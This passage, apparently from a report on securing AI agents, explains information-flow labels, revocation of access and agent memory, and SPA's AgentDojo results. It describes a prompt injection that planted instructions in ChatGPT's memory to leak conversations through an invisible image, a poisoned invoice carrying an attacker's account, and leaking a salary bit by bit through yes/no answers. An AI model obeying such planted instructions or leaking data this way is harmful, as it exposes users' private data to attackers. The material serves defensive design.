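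Prudentia has no general way to declassify data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Instead, a person must approve the specific action. In the analyst's example, the approval covers sending one report to one recipient. If the head of HR had declassified the salary rows instead, the agent could have sent them to anyone.

Without a rule for routine releases, the head of HR would have to approve each report herself. She could decide that the finance director may see monthly overtime totals for departments with at least five people. Ordinary software can apply this rule if it calculates the totals directly from the table. A model's summary is harder to clear, because software can't easily detect whether a sentence like "one of the senior planners now earns more than her manager" reveals a salary.

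An agent allowed to release only short answers can still reveal a secret through many of them. A yes or no carries one bit, but with 20 such answers the agent can reveal any whole-number salary up to a million by repeatedly halving the range, since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. As with totals from a database, the limit has to cover all the answers together.

### What remains after access ends

An agent with memory keeps data from one task to the next. Suppose it reads the logistics salaries on Monday and saves a summary. On Tuesday the analyst hands logistics over to a colleague, and the database stops returning those rows to her. On Wednesday she asks for an updated report. The agent can no longer query the rows, but it still has the summary. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of revocation depends on how far the data or the request has already traveled:

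| Where the salary data is | Effect of revoking access to the table | What else the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the table | Blocks the next read | Nothing more needed |
| In the agent's memory, a summary or a cache | None | Check permission again before reuse, or delete the copy |
| In a helper agent's context | None | Stop the helper, or restrict what it may send |
| In an email already submitted | None | Ask the mail service to cancel it |
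| With the recipient | None | Nothing that reliably recalls it |

If an agent submits a request to send an email and the mail service doesn't respond in time, the company may not know whether the email went out. Revoking the agent's permission prevents another attempt but doesn't show what happened to the first. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and the permission it relied on until the service confirms the outcome.

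Another problem arises when several people share a helper. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps a shared helper available as long as at least one valid chain of authorization leads to it. That is sensible for the other users, but a helper that stays active for the analyst's colleague may still have the salary rows it read for the analyst in its context.

An attack can also persist in an agent's memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a malicious document or website could plant instructions in the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker by hiding them in the address of an invisible image.

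Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, designed a system that carries labels from one request to the next. In their example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's bank account, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA handles this in four steps:

1. On Monday it saves the invoice details, their label and a short description of what they are.
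2. On Tuesday the planning model receives only the description. It writes a complete plan that refers to the saved item.
3. Before any tool runs, a checker restores the item's label and follows it through the plan. If the payment tool accepts only trusted data, the checker rejects the plan.
4. If the plan passes, SPA fetches the saved details and carries out exactly that plan.

SPA also covers the indirect leak that Fides leaves open. A step that depends on a condition takes on that condition's label, so a plan to visit the supplier's price page only when payroll is over budget would count as using salary data.

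Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no flow control | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests, flow control | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests, no flow control | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests, flow control | 0.2% | 35.3% |

The 0.2% includes two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan, so the true figure may be zero. But few attacks would have succeeded without flow control. Of 949 attacks on single requests, it stopped four that would otherwise have succeeded, and it cut the number of completed tasks almost in half, mostly because the checker blocked untrusted results from reaching tools that required trusted data. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used hardly tests memory. Hiding saved values from the planner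 reduced reuse only slightly. When a request needed an item that an earlier one had saved, the plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with flow control and 95.4% without.

Carrying a label forward doesn't deal with revocation by itself, because SPA restores the label that it saved with the data. If Monday's label lists the analyst as a reader, it will still list her on Wednesday. A company could instead save a list of the sources behind each summary and work out the permitted readers whenever the agent reuses it. For a summary $m$ drawn from sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$, they would be

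$$R_{\text{now}}(m) = R_{\text{now}}(s_1) \cap \dots \cap R_{\text{now}}(s_n).$$

After Tuesday, the analyst may no longer read the logistics rows, so the agent can't use the summary for her. She also loses the marketing figures in it, but the agent can fetch those again. If the company decides to delete the logistics data from the agent's memory, the list of sources also shows which summaries contain some of it.

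### How the two controls divide the work

A company that fears leaks and has only a gate must keep salaries and outside email apart, for instance by banning any task that combines them. Flow rules make that ban unnecessary. One helper agent can read the salaries while another, which has never received them, writes to the supplier about delivery dates. The analyst gets both jobs done in one task, and the salaries can't reach the supplier.

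The gate helps in return by keeping labels loose. If the report needs only monthly overtime totals, the database can return those in place of individual rows:

| What the agent reads | Who may receive the report without special approval |
|---|---|
| Budget memo and salary rows | Analyst, head of HR |
| Budget memo and approved overtime totals | Analyst, head of HR, finance director |

If the agent reads only the totals, it can send the report to the finance director without anyone having to declassify anything. Reading less also protects against labeling faults. If a tool returns salary rows without a label, the flow rules have no label to check, but rows the agent never read can't leak from its context.

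The company needs limits on what the agent may read as well as flow rules, because the finance team's mailbox probably holds years of attachments that nobody has labeled. Treating them all as public would disable the flow rules, and giving them all the strictest label would stop the agent from writing to anyone but the analyst once it had opened one. Until someone labels them, the company's best protection is to let the agent open only the budget folder.
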